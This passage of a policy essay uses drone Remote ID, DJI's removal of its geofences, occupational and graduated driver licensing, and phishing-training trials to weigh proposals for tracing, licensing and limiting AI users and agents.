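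Comparing drone imports with registrations gives only weak evidence that people are avoiding registration. About 374,000 drones in the weight range that requires registration entered the country in 2023. That year, about 73,000 new hobbyists registered, and commercial operators registered about 125,000 drones. Hobbyists who were already registered may have bought many of the other 176,000, and some may have remained unsold. The FAA also gives conflicting import totals for later years.

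Evidence on Remote ID compliance is also weak. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study by a group of universities for the FAA, reports that half of commercial registrations listed Remote ID equipment in April 2025, compared with 30.5% of hobby registrations. *Three Take-Aways From the FAA's Assure A50 sUAS Traffic Analysis Study* (McNabb, 2025) describes these as the shares of drones actually broadcasting, but registry data can't establish that. Some hobbyists may fly only at approved sites, where Remote ID isn't required, and others may have compliant drones they never listed. ASSURE's sensors couldn't measure compliance either, because they detect only drones that broadcast.

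The sensor data showed how much broadcasting depends on the drone's maker. About a third of the drones that ASSURE classified by weight were under 250 grams. These drones were broadcasting even though their owners had no duty to broadcast if they were flying for fun.

Owners seem much less likely to add a transmitter themselves. The law firm Rupprecht Law examined registered aircraft from four makers and found 4,757 that apparently lacked approved built-in Remote ID. Only 18 of these had an identity number matching a maker of add-on transmitters. The firm checked registry entries, not the aircraft themselves, but the share with add-on transmitters would be very low even if the count were far off.

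### Can the police use the signal?

Auditors have repeatedly found that the authorities struggle to identify drone pilots. In 2016 the transport department's inspector general published *FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. According to Flying's *DOT’s Office of Inspector General Critical of FAA’s Drone Oversight*, the report's findings included difficulty identifying and penalising operators and too little training for inspectors. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* that some police forces didn't know what information to send the FAA.

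Remote ID was supposed to help police trace drones, but the police agencies that GAO contacted for *Drones* (2024) knew little about it. GAO also found that local police might lack the equipment to read the signal. Months later, local police still could not look up owners themselves, according to Fox News' *Mystery drones could be identified faster using new detection tool*. In June 2025, a presidential order called for police to get automated access to this information.

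Access to names helps only if someone receives the drone's signal. ASSURE cites its sensor supplier's estimate that the signal can be received from about three nautical miles away in built-up areas and seven in the countryside. Most recorded flights lasted less than five minutes, so an officer without a receiver already nearby would usually arrive too late. The FAA considered making drones also send their data over the internet, which would have left a central record, but dropped the idea after public objections and technical problems.

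The signal can show a drone's model and movements without showing who owns it. In February 2024, ASSURE's sensors recorded a drone hitting a skyscraper in Indianapolis about 658 feet above the ground. The researchers identified it as a DJI Mini 3 and reconstructed its fall, but they had no way to look up its owner. The FAA might not have been able to either, because that model weighs about 249 grams and a hobbyist would not have had to register it.

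A registry also creates a target for thieves. The inspector general later warned, in *FAA Lacks Sufficient Security Controls and Contingency Planning for Its DroneZone System*, that the FAA was not adequately protecting the system that holds pilots' details.

Penalties for breaking drone rules are rare. Between October 2022 and June 2024, the FAA proposed fines totalling $341,413 against 27 people. It says it receives more than 100 reports of drones near airports each month, which would be over 2,000 in that period. Many of those reports would not have involved a proven offence, and some of the fines were for flights away from airports, but a pilot who broke the rules had little reason to expect a fine.

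### Why sightings are a poor measure of danger

Pilots of crewed aircraft reported an average of 147 drone sightings a month in 2016 and 188 a month in the first three quarters of 2017, according to *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope* (Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues, 2019). FAA figures for the first three months of 2025 show 411 reports near airports, or 137 a month, which was about a quarter more than a year earlier but below the 2017 rate.

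Neither the rise nor the fall is strong evidence of a change in collision risk. Pilots can mistake a bird or balloon for a drone, and they report more when drones are in the news, as they were after a wave of mysterious sightings over New Jersey in late 2024. They also miss most real drones. Embry-Riddle's *Most Drones in Controlled Airspace Lack FAA Approval* describes research in which skilled pilots approaching a runway usually failed to see a drone, especially one that was hovering.

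ASSURE found that the areas near three airports where its sensors detected the most drones did not predict where pilots had reported seeing them. The test was weak because there were only 28 reports in about ten years, 21 of them around Daytona Beach. Still, one would expect at least some relationship if sightings closely tracked drone traffic. Counts of collisions would be more reliable, but collisions are too rare to show quickly whether a rule is working.

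Crop-spraying pilots face a greater danger because they fly very low. AVweb's *Ag Aircraft Drone Encounters Increased In 2025 Season* reports that their encounters with drones rose in 2025. The head of their trade association says it is almost impossible to see a drone while spraying at up to 140 mph, so many of these encounters probably go unreported too.

### DJI removes its barriers

DJI, a Chinese company, made more than 96% of the drones that sensors detected in a later ASSURE study reported by Unmanned Airspace. For over a decade, its software had stopped drones from entering some sensitive areas, such as the airspace around major airports, unless the pilot unlocked those areas. On 13 January 2025, the company announced that it would replace these restrictions in the United States with warnings, which a pilot can dismiss.

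DJI said that the FAA had never required the barriers and that the change returned control to operators, who bear final legal responsibility. It also argued that Remote ID now gave authorities a way to enforce the rules. The barriers had sometimes delayed people with permission to fly, including emergency services. Brendan Schulman, a former head of policy at DJI, replied that automatic barriers had contributed greatly to safety and that removing them could have a large effect on pilots who knew little about airspace restrictions.

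ASSURE likewise predicted more flights into protected areas. Its reasoning is plausible, because a barrier works even on someone who has never read the rules, unlike a warning, which the pilot must heed. DJI's reliance on Remote ID was also premature, because many police forces could not use it.

But the barriers had never ensured that pilots had permission. In 2019, while the barriers were still in place, Embry-Riddle researchers could match only 19 of 271 flights near Daytona Beach's airport to an approval in the FAA's automated system. Some of the other pilots may have gotten permission another way.

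The data collected since the change don't settle the dispute. DroneXL links the loss of the barriers to the later study's finding that 58% of drone activity in mapped areas near airports was above the height limit. But such activity was also common before the change. In ASSURE's earlier study, 38% of the signals recorded in the mapped area around Terre Haute, Indiana, came from above the limit, and at Daytona Beach only 11% came from below it. The studies covered different places, and some pilots had separate permission to exceed the limits, so the 58% figure can't show whether such activity rose or fell. A fair test would compare the same airports before and after the change, and count entries into the areas that DJI used to block.

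The best-known drone collision of that month happened four days before DJI's announcement, so the change didn't cause it. A man launched a drone from a car park in Santa Monica to look at the Palisades fire near Los Angeles. He flew it about a mile and a half, lost sight of it and hit a firefighting plane, making a hole in the wing. The plane landed safely. The pilot of the drone pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and agreed to pay for the damage and do community service, and a judge sentenced him to 14 days in prison. Investigators had pieces of the drone, which the police rarely have after an illegal flight.

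### What traceability needs

Tracing deters people only if the device identifies itself by default, the police can read the signal, and a penalty follows. Strengthening one of these does little if another is very weak. As an invented example, suppose 80% of drones that break a rule are broadcasting, the police receive and identify 10% of those signals, and a quarter of those cases end in a fine. The chance of a fine is then 2%. Making every drone broadcast would raise it only to 2.5%, while enabling the police to identify half of the signals would raise it to 10%.

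A hosted AI service meets the first condition better than a drone does. The provider receives every request, wherever the user is, and can record which account sent it, so the user has no transmitter to install or switch on. The account may still be under a false name, and identity checks and trusted access schemes only partly solve that problem. But payment details or an internet address will often help the police find the person.

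The second condition is harder to compare because Remote ID reveals where someone is flying in shared airspace, while a chatbot's records may contain medical questions or business secrets. The police should therefore need a legal order to see those records, even though this slows access. A provider can also spot misuse that no victim has noticed and close the user's account, whereas the FAA has no comparable way to ground a drone.

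An open-weight model is more like a home-built drone with no transmitter, but its misuse is harder to trace. A drone has to be physically present to hit an aircraft, so it may leave wreckage, and its pilot is usually nearby. A person running a model on their own computer can use it to write a fraudulent message to a victim on another continent, and the message need not contain any trace of the model. Requiring every downloaded model to identify its user would depend on users leaving that feature switched on, and people planning a crime would be the most likely to remove it. The police would do better to trace the money or the account that sent the message, as they would if a person had written it.

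Some small drones broadcast identifying information even though the law doesn't require it. Makers of open-weight models could similarly have their models mark images by default, which would help trace careless users.

An AI provider that replaced a refusal with a warning would make the same choice as DJI. Its records would still help identify someone who ignored the warning, but only after the harm. Unlike DJI's critics, the provider could measure the effect directly by first testing the change on some users.

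## What do licences, tests and compulsory training achieve?

Limiting what beginners may do appears to prevent more harm than making them take a course. Teenagers have fewer crashes when the law restricts driving at night and with friends, while driving courses have shown little benefit in trials. Training office workers to recognise fraudulent emails has also had little effect. Licences for skilled work raise prices more reliably than they raise quality, although they have probably saved lives in at least one field. No government appears to require ordinary people to pass a test before using AI, but there have been proposals.

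### Licences to work

An occupational licence is a government's permission to do work that is otherwise illegal. Applicants usually have to complete training, pass an exam and pay a fee. Many must then take regular courses, known as continuing education, to keep the licence. A licensing board can suspend or remove it for misconduct. About one in five employed American adults under 65 holds a licence, as Kleiner and Soltas report in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2022).

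US states set different licensing rules for the same work, so researchers can compare them. Minnesota, for example, licenses dental assistants, while Wisconsin does not. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) studied more than a million requests on an American website where people hire plumbers, painters and other home-service workers. Where licensing rules were stricter by one standard deviation (a measure of how much the rules vary), customers received 2.2% fewer quotes and paid 3.2% more. They did not give better ratings and were no more likely to use the website again.

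Customers also gave little weight to licences. The website displayed a badge once it had confirmed a worker's licence, usually about six days after the worker sent in proof. The badge had no detectable effect on the worker's chance of being hired, whereas a first customer review raised that chance.

These results may miss some of the harms that licences are meant to prevent. A customer can see whether a new shower works but may not discover dangerous wiring until there is a fire. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that ratings leave out hidden dangers and that even their large sample might miss rare disasters.

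Licences can also make help harder to find. A research brief from the Cato Institute (2023), a think tank that generally favours less regulation, compares neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders. Home-service workers were 13.9 percentage points (25%) less likely to accept a customer's request where the task required a licence.

Kleiner and Soltas estimate that, in occupations only some states license, licensing raised wages by 15% and cut employment by 29%. Customers valued the work more, but this offset only about 80% of the rise in price. Licensing reduced the total benefit to workers and customers by about 12%. The estimate doesn't apply to occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine and law. Extending the model to these occupations implies that licensing does more good than harm, but there are no states without licensing to test this against.

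Better evidence that licences protect people comes from history. Anderson and colleagues studied American midwives between 1900 and 1940, when states and cities introduced licences at different times, and estimated that licensing reduced deaths among mothers by about 7%. By contrast, Kleiner and Kudrle (2000) found from dental records that Air Force recruits from states with stricter licensing of dentists did not have healthier teeth, although dental care in those states cost more. One explanation is that introducing a licence keeps out people with no training, while tightening an already demanding one excludes people who would have done the job well.

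Licences also exist for reasons other than safety. *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) finds that states were more likely to regulate an occupation once its members had formed a professional association. Existing workers gain if a licence keeps out competitors, so an AI licence designed by people who already hold AI qualifications would need scrutiny.

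Continuing education has modest benefits, at least in medicine. In 2021 Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, reviewed more than 200 studies and found that educational meetings raised the share of health workers following recommended practice by about seven percentage points. Patients' health improved less. These meetings often teach one specific practice, such as when to prescribe a drug, which is easier than teaching someone to be careful in general.

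### How often boards remove a licence

Licensing boards often take no action against professionals with a record of problems. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, examined national records from 1990 to 2009 and found 10,672 doctors whose hospitals had restricted or withdrawn their right to practise there. State boards had taken no action against the licences of 55% of them.

Acting could do a lot of good, because a few doctors account for many of the injuries that lead to compensation. Studdert and colleagues found that 1% of American doctors were responsible for 32% of paid malpractice claims between 2005 and 2014. In a later study of about 480,000 doctors, they found that more than 90% of those with at least five paid claims were still practising.

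A paid claim does not prove that a doctor is dangerous, because surgeons face more claims than most other doctors and insurers sometimes settle weak cases. Removing the 1% would therefore not prevent a third of future injuries. But these figures suggest that studies of licensing measure the effect of entry requirements much more than that of firm discipline. Courts have similarly been lenient with most lawyers who submit filings containing AI errors.

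Many people keep driving after their licence is suspended, because they still have a car. In 1995, California began impounding such drivers' vehicles for 30 days. DeYoung (1999) compared drivers who lost their vehicles with similar drivers from the year before, and found about 25% fewer crashes over the following year among first offenders and 38% fewer among repeat offenders. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that withdrawing permission works better when the means of causing harm is taken away too.

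An AI provider that closes an account falls between these two, because it cuts off access to its own model but not to the alternatives.

### How beginners learn to drive

American 16-year-olds crash about four times as often per kilometre as drivers aged 30 to 59, according to *The association between graduated driver licensing laws and travel behaviors among adolescents*. Graduated licensing is meant to reduce this risk by lifting restrictions on beginners in stages. At first, learners may drive only with a fully licensed driver beside them. They may then drive alone, but not late at night and, in many states, not with young passengers. A full licence removes these limits.

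New Zealand introduced the first full graduated driver licensing scheme in 1987, according to *Pathways linking car transport for young adults and the public health*. Florida followed in 1996, and every American state had some version by 2012.

Crashes among teenage drivers have usually fallen after such laws took effect. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, an overview of earlier reviews, includes a 2011 review of 34 studies that found fewer crashes. The overview also lists a smaller 1999 review as finding no reduction. Neither review included a randomised trial, since a state can't easily apply different driving laws to neighbouring teenagers.

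According to *Description of Various Factors Contributing to Traffic Accidents in Youth*, after a 2007 Massachusetts law placed limits on beginner drivers, crashes fell by 37% among drivers aged 16 and 17, 25% among those aged 18 to 20, and 15% among those aged 25 to 29. The limits did not apply to the oldest group, so its 15% fall is a rough measure of how much crashes would have fallen without the law. On that assumption, the law reduced crashes among the youngest drivers by about 26%.

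In Queensland, Australia, crashes involving new drivers also fell faster than other crashes after the state strengthened its graduated licensing scheme. But *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions* reports that the fall in new drivers' share of fatal and serious crashes was not statistically significant.

Graduated licensing may only delay some fatal crashes. Masten and colleagues (2011) found that strong graduated licensing laws in the United States were associated with a 26% lower rate of fatal crashes among 16-year-olds but a 12% higher rate among 18-year-olds, with no significant change for ages 16 to 19 as a whole. Some teenagers may have waited until 18, when the limits no longer applied to them in most states, and then started driving with less practice.

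Driver education, which researchers have tested in randomised trials, has done worse. The largest trial began in DeKalb County, Georgia, in the late 1970s and assigned more than 16,000 school students to a long course, a short course or no school course. A later analysis found that students offered the long course got their licences sooner and were no less likely to crash. In 2001 a Cochrane review of three trials, with about 18,000 students, found no evidence that driver education in schools reduced crashes, and warned that it might increase them by putting teenagers on the road earlier.

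Courses for people who already have a licence don't help much either. Another Cochrane review combined 24 trials with more than 300,000 drivers and found a 2% reduction in crashes, which could have been due to chance.

Students in these trials who took no school course still had to learn to drive and pass a test, so the trials don't show that driving tests are useless. A 2015 study of more than 150,000 young drivers in Nebraska found fewer crashes among those who took driver education than among those who recorded hours of supervised practice instead. But families chose between the two, and the more cautious ones may have picked the course.

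### Training people to spot phishing

Phishing messages trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of this practice with 19,789 staff at UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. Each person received one fake email a month for eight months. Four groups saw different kinds of lesson if they clicked, and a fifth saw only an error page.

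On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower. The email's content mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but nearly 31% clicked on one about holiday policy. By the end, 56% of the staff had clicked on at least one email. The hospital's compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference, since people who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it more than a year earlier.

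Few people paid attention to the lessons. People completed only 24% of them and spent less than ten seconds on more than half. Those who finished an interactive lesson were less likely to click on later emails than those who left one unfinished, but this may be because careful people are more likely to finish.

Making training compulsory might help if the problem is that people skip it. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) followed about 1,300 employees at 20 companies in one European group during 2024. Anyone who fell for a fake email had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year.

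This is the most encouraging result, but the study had no untrained group for comparison. One email fooled 36% of recipients and others fooled nobody, so a different mix of emails could have changed the failure rate without anyone learning anything. Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of people who failed once did not fail again. That could happen without learning too, since someone with a constant 5% chance of failing each test would pass nine more in a row 63% of the time.

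In a trial of compulsory training, Rozema and Davis (2025, *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*) randomly assigned 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm to a lecture course, a lecture course with exercises, or no training before the test. Neither course significantly reduced clicks or increased reports of suspicious emails. But the untrained group had only 462 people, so the trial could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in San Diego.

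Training may even backfire. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a 15-month experiment with more than 14,000 employees of one company. It found that lessons given after someone clicked on a phishing email could make them more likely to fall for later ones. According to Ho and colleagues, a follow-up by Lain's team, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found that training had a small benefit, but a simple email warning of consequences worked just as well. The follow-up also warns that training can make employees overconfident.

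Employers often respond to repeated mistakes with more training. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 fake phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university staff. People who clicked on one email had a 20% chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of that gap came from lasting differences between people, not from the effects of the last click or lesson. Some jobs, for example, may involve opening many unfamiliar documents. Stronger technical protection may therefore help these people more than further training.

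Google has required its staff to use physical security keys since early 2017. In 2018, it said that none of its more than 85,000 employees had had a work account taken over through phishing since then. This is the company's own account and there was no comparison group, but the keys probably helped because they don't work on fake sites. Employees can still help by reporting suspicious emails. In Lain and colleagues' experiment, these reports let the company detect new phishing campaigns quickly, without everyone having to spot every email.

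### Why limits may work better than lessons

Training prevents harm only if people remember it at the right moment, whereas limits also protect people who are tired or distracted. A ban on night driving removes a dangerous situation, and a security key makes one kind of mistake much less harmful. Impounding a car works even if the driver's character doesn't change.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to lessons. Researchers tested driver education and phishing training in randomised trials, while the evidence for graduated licensing and impoundment comes from weaker designs, which can make a policy look better than it is. For example, the Nebraska driving study and the study by Tóth and colleagues both found larger benefits from training than the randomised trials did. But graduated licensing has reduced crashes among the youngest drivers in several places, and classroom courses have no similar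 body of evidence.

Limits, unlike lessons, also stop people from doing some useful things. A teenager who can't drive at night may be unable to take an evening job, and an AI user with a low spending limit may be unable to finish legitimate work.

### Proposals to license AI users

*The AI Driver's Licence*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, proposes requiring a licence to use advanced AI systems. Applicants would spend five to twelve hours studying and taking an exam. An international body such as the International Organization for Standardization would set the requirements, independent organisations would issue the licences, and governments would audit them. Companies offering the systems would have to check that their users were licensed.

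The proposal takes its name from driver licensing but leaves out its graduated limits. It recommends a single licence for all advanced systems, instead of separate classes, and rejects background checks because they would add cost and delay. The licence would therefore require mostly a course and an exam. The Pakistani doctors who followed errors deliberately planted in AI output had already completed a longer course than the one proposed.

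The licence would also miss many dangerous users. The essay suggests covering systems in the "high-risk" category of the EU's AI Act, a category that depends largely on what a system is for. A shopkeeper who used AI to sort job applications would need a licence, but someone using a general chatbot to plan a fraud might not. Extending the requirement to all of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would solve that problem, but even at five hours each it would take six billion hours.

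A 2025 New York State Assembly bill, *An Act to amend the general business law*, sponsored by Clyde Vanel and others, would require users of some AI systems to swear an oath rather than pass a test. It would cover systems that can produce convincing text, images, audio or video, and those that can be used for secret surveillance. Before opening an account, a user would have to affirm under penalty of perjury that they would not use the system for illegal activity, unlawful harassment or defamation, or to spread falsehoods intended to mislead the public or cause panic. A false statement would be a misdemeanour.

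The provider would have to send every oath to the state's attorney general within 30 days. If it knowingly failed to collect or submit one, it would owe $3,000 or three times its profit from that user, whichever was greater. A provider that knowingly skipped 100,000 oaths would owe at least $300 million. For open-source systems, the platform that hosts them would have the duty.

Users who break the oath could be hard to prosecute. Someone who signs honestly and later changes their mind has broken a promise, but may not have made a false statement. A prosecutor would probably have to prove what the user intended when they opened the account. Most of the conduct the oath covers is already unlawful, so the oath would add little deterrence for people willing to break the law. It might help to trace them, because it would record a name and address, but the bill does not require the provider to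 check either.

New York has not enacted the bill. FastDemocracy's *A 1342* (2025) shows that the Assembly sent it back to the consumer affairs committee in January 2026 and lists no votes on it. An earlier version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2024), came from Senator Jeremy Cooney.

Other licensing proposals would put the duty on companies. The New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill A8195* would require licences for high-risk AI systems. A 2023 plan by US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley would have required companies working on models like GPT-4 to get licences, according to WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023). A regulator could inspect a few dozen developers far more thoroughly than it could assess a billion users.

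Governments have gone further with compulsory training at work. A 2025 Texas law requires many state and local government employees to take certified AI training, and the EU requires employers to support their staff's AI literacy. The phishing trials suggest that a general annual course will change little. Training in one specific task, such as looking up a citation in a court database, is more likely to work, judging by the Cochrane review of medical education.

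### A graduated licence for AI agents

Providers could copy the more successful part of driver licensing, the gradual lifting of restrictions, without requiring an exam. A provider could start a new shop's AI agent with a low spending limit and a short list of suppliers, then relax both in stages. The shopkeeper would learn how the agent fails while its mistakes still cost little.

This would do less to stop deliberate misuse. A fraudster could behave well for a month or buy an older account, just as some teenagers wait until the driving restrictions no longer apply. But opening thousands of accounts at once would still be slower and more expensive.

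The provider would also need a good reason to relax the limits. Beginners usually drive more safely with practice, but people who supervise AI agents may become less careful, as Anthropic's testers did during long sessions. If a provider raised a shopkeeper's limit after the shopkeeper had approved 50 orders, it might be giving more freedom to someone who had stopped reading them. The provider would learn more by occasionally inserting a harmless but obviously wrong order and checking whether the shopkeeper rejected it.
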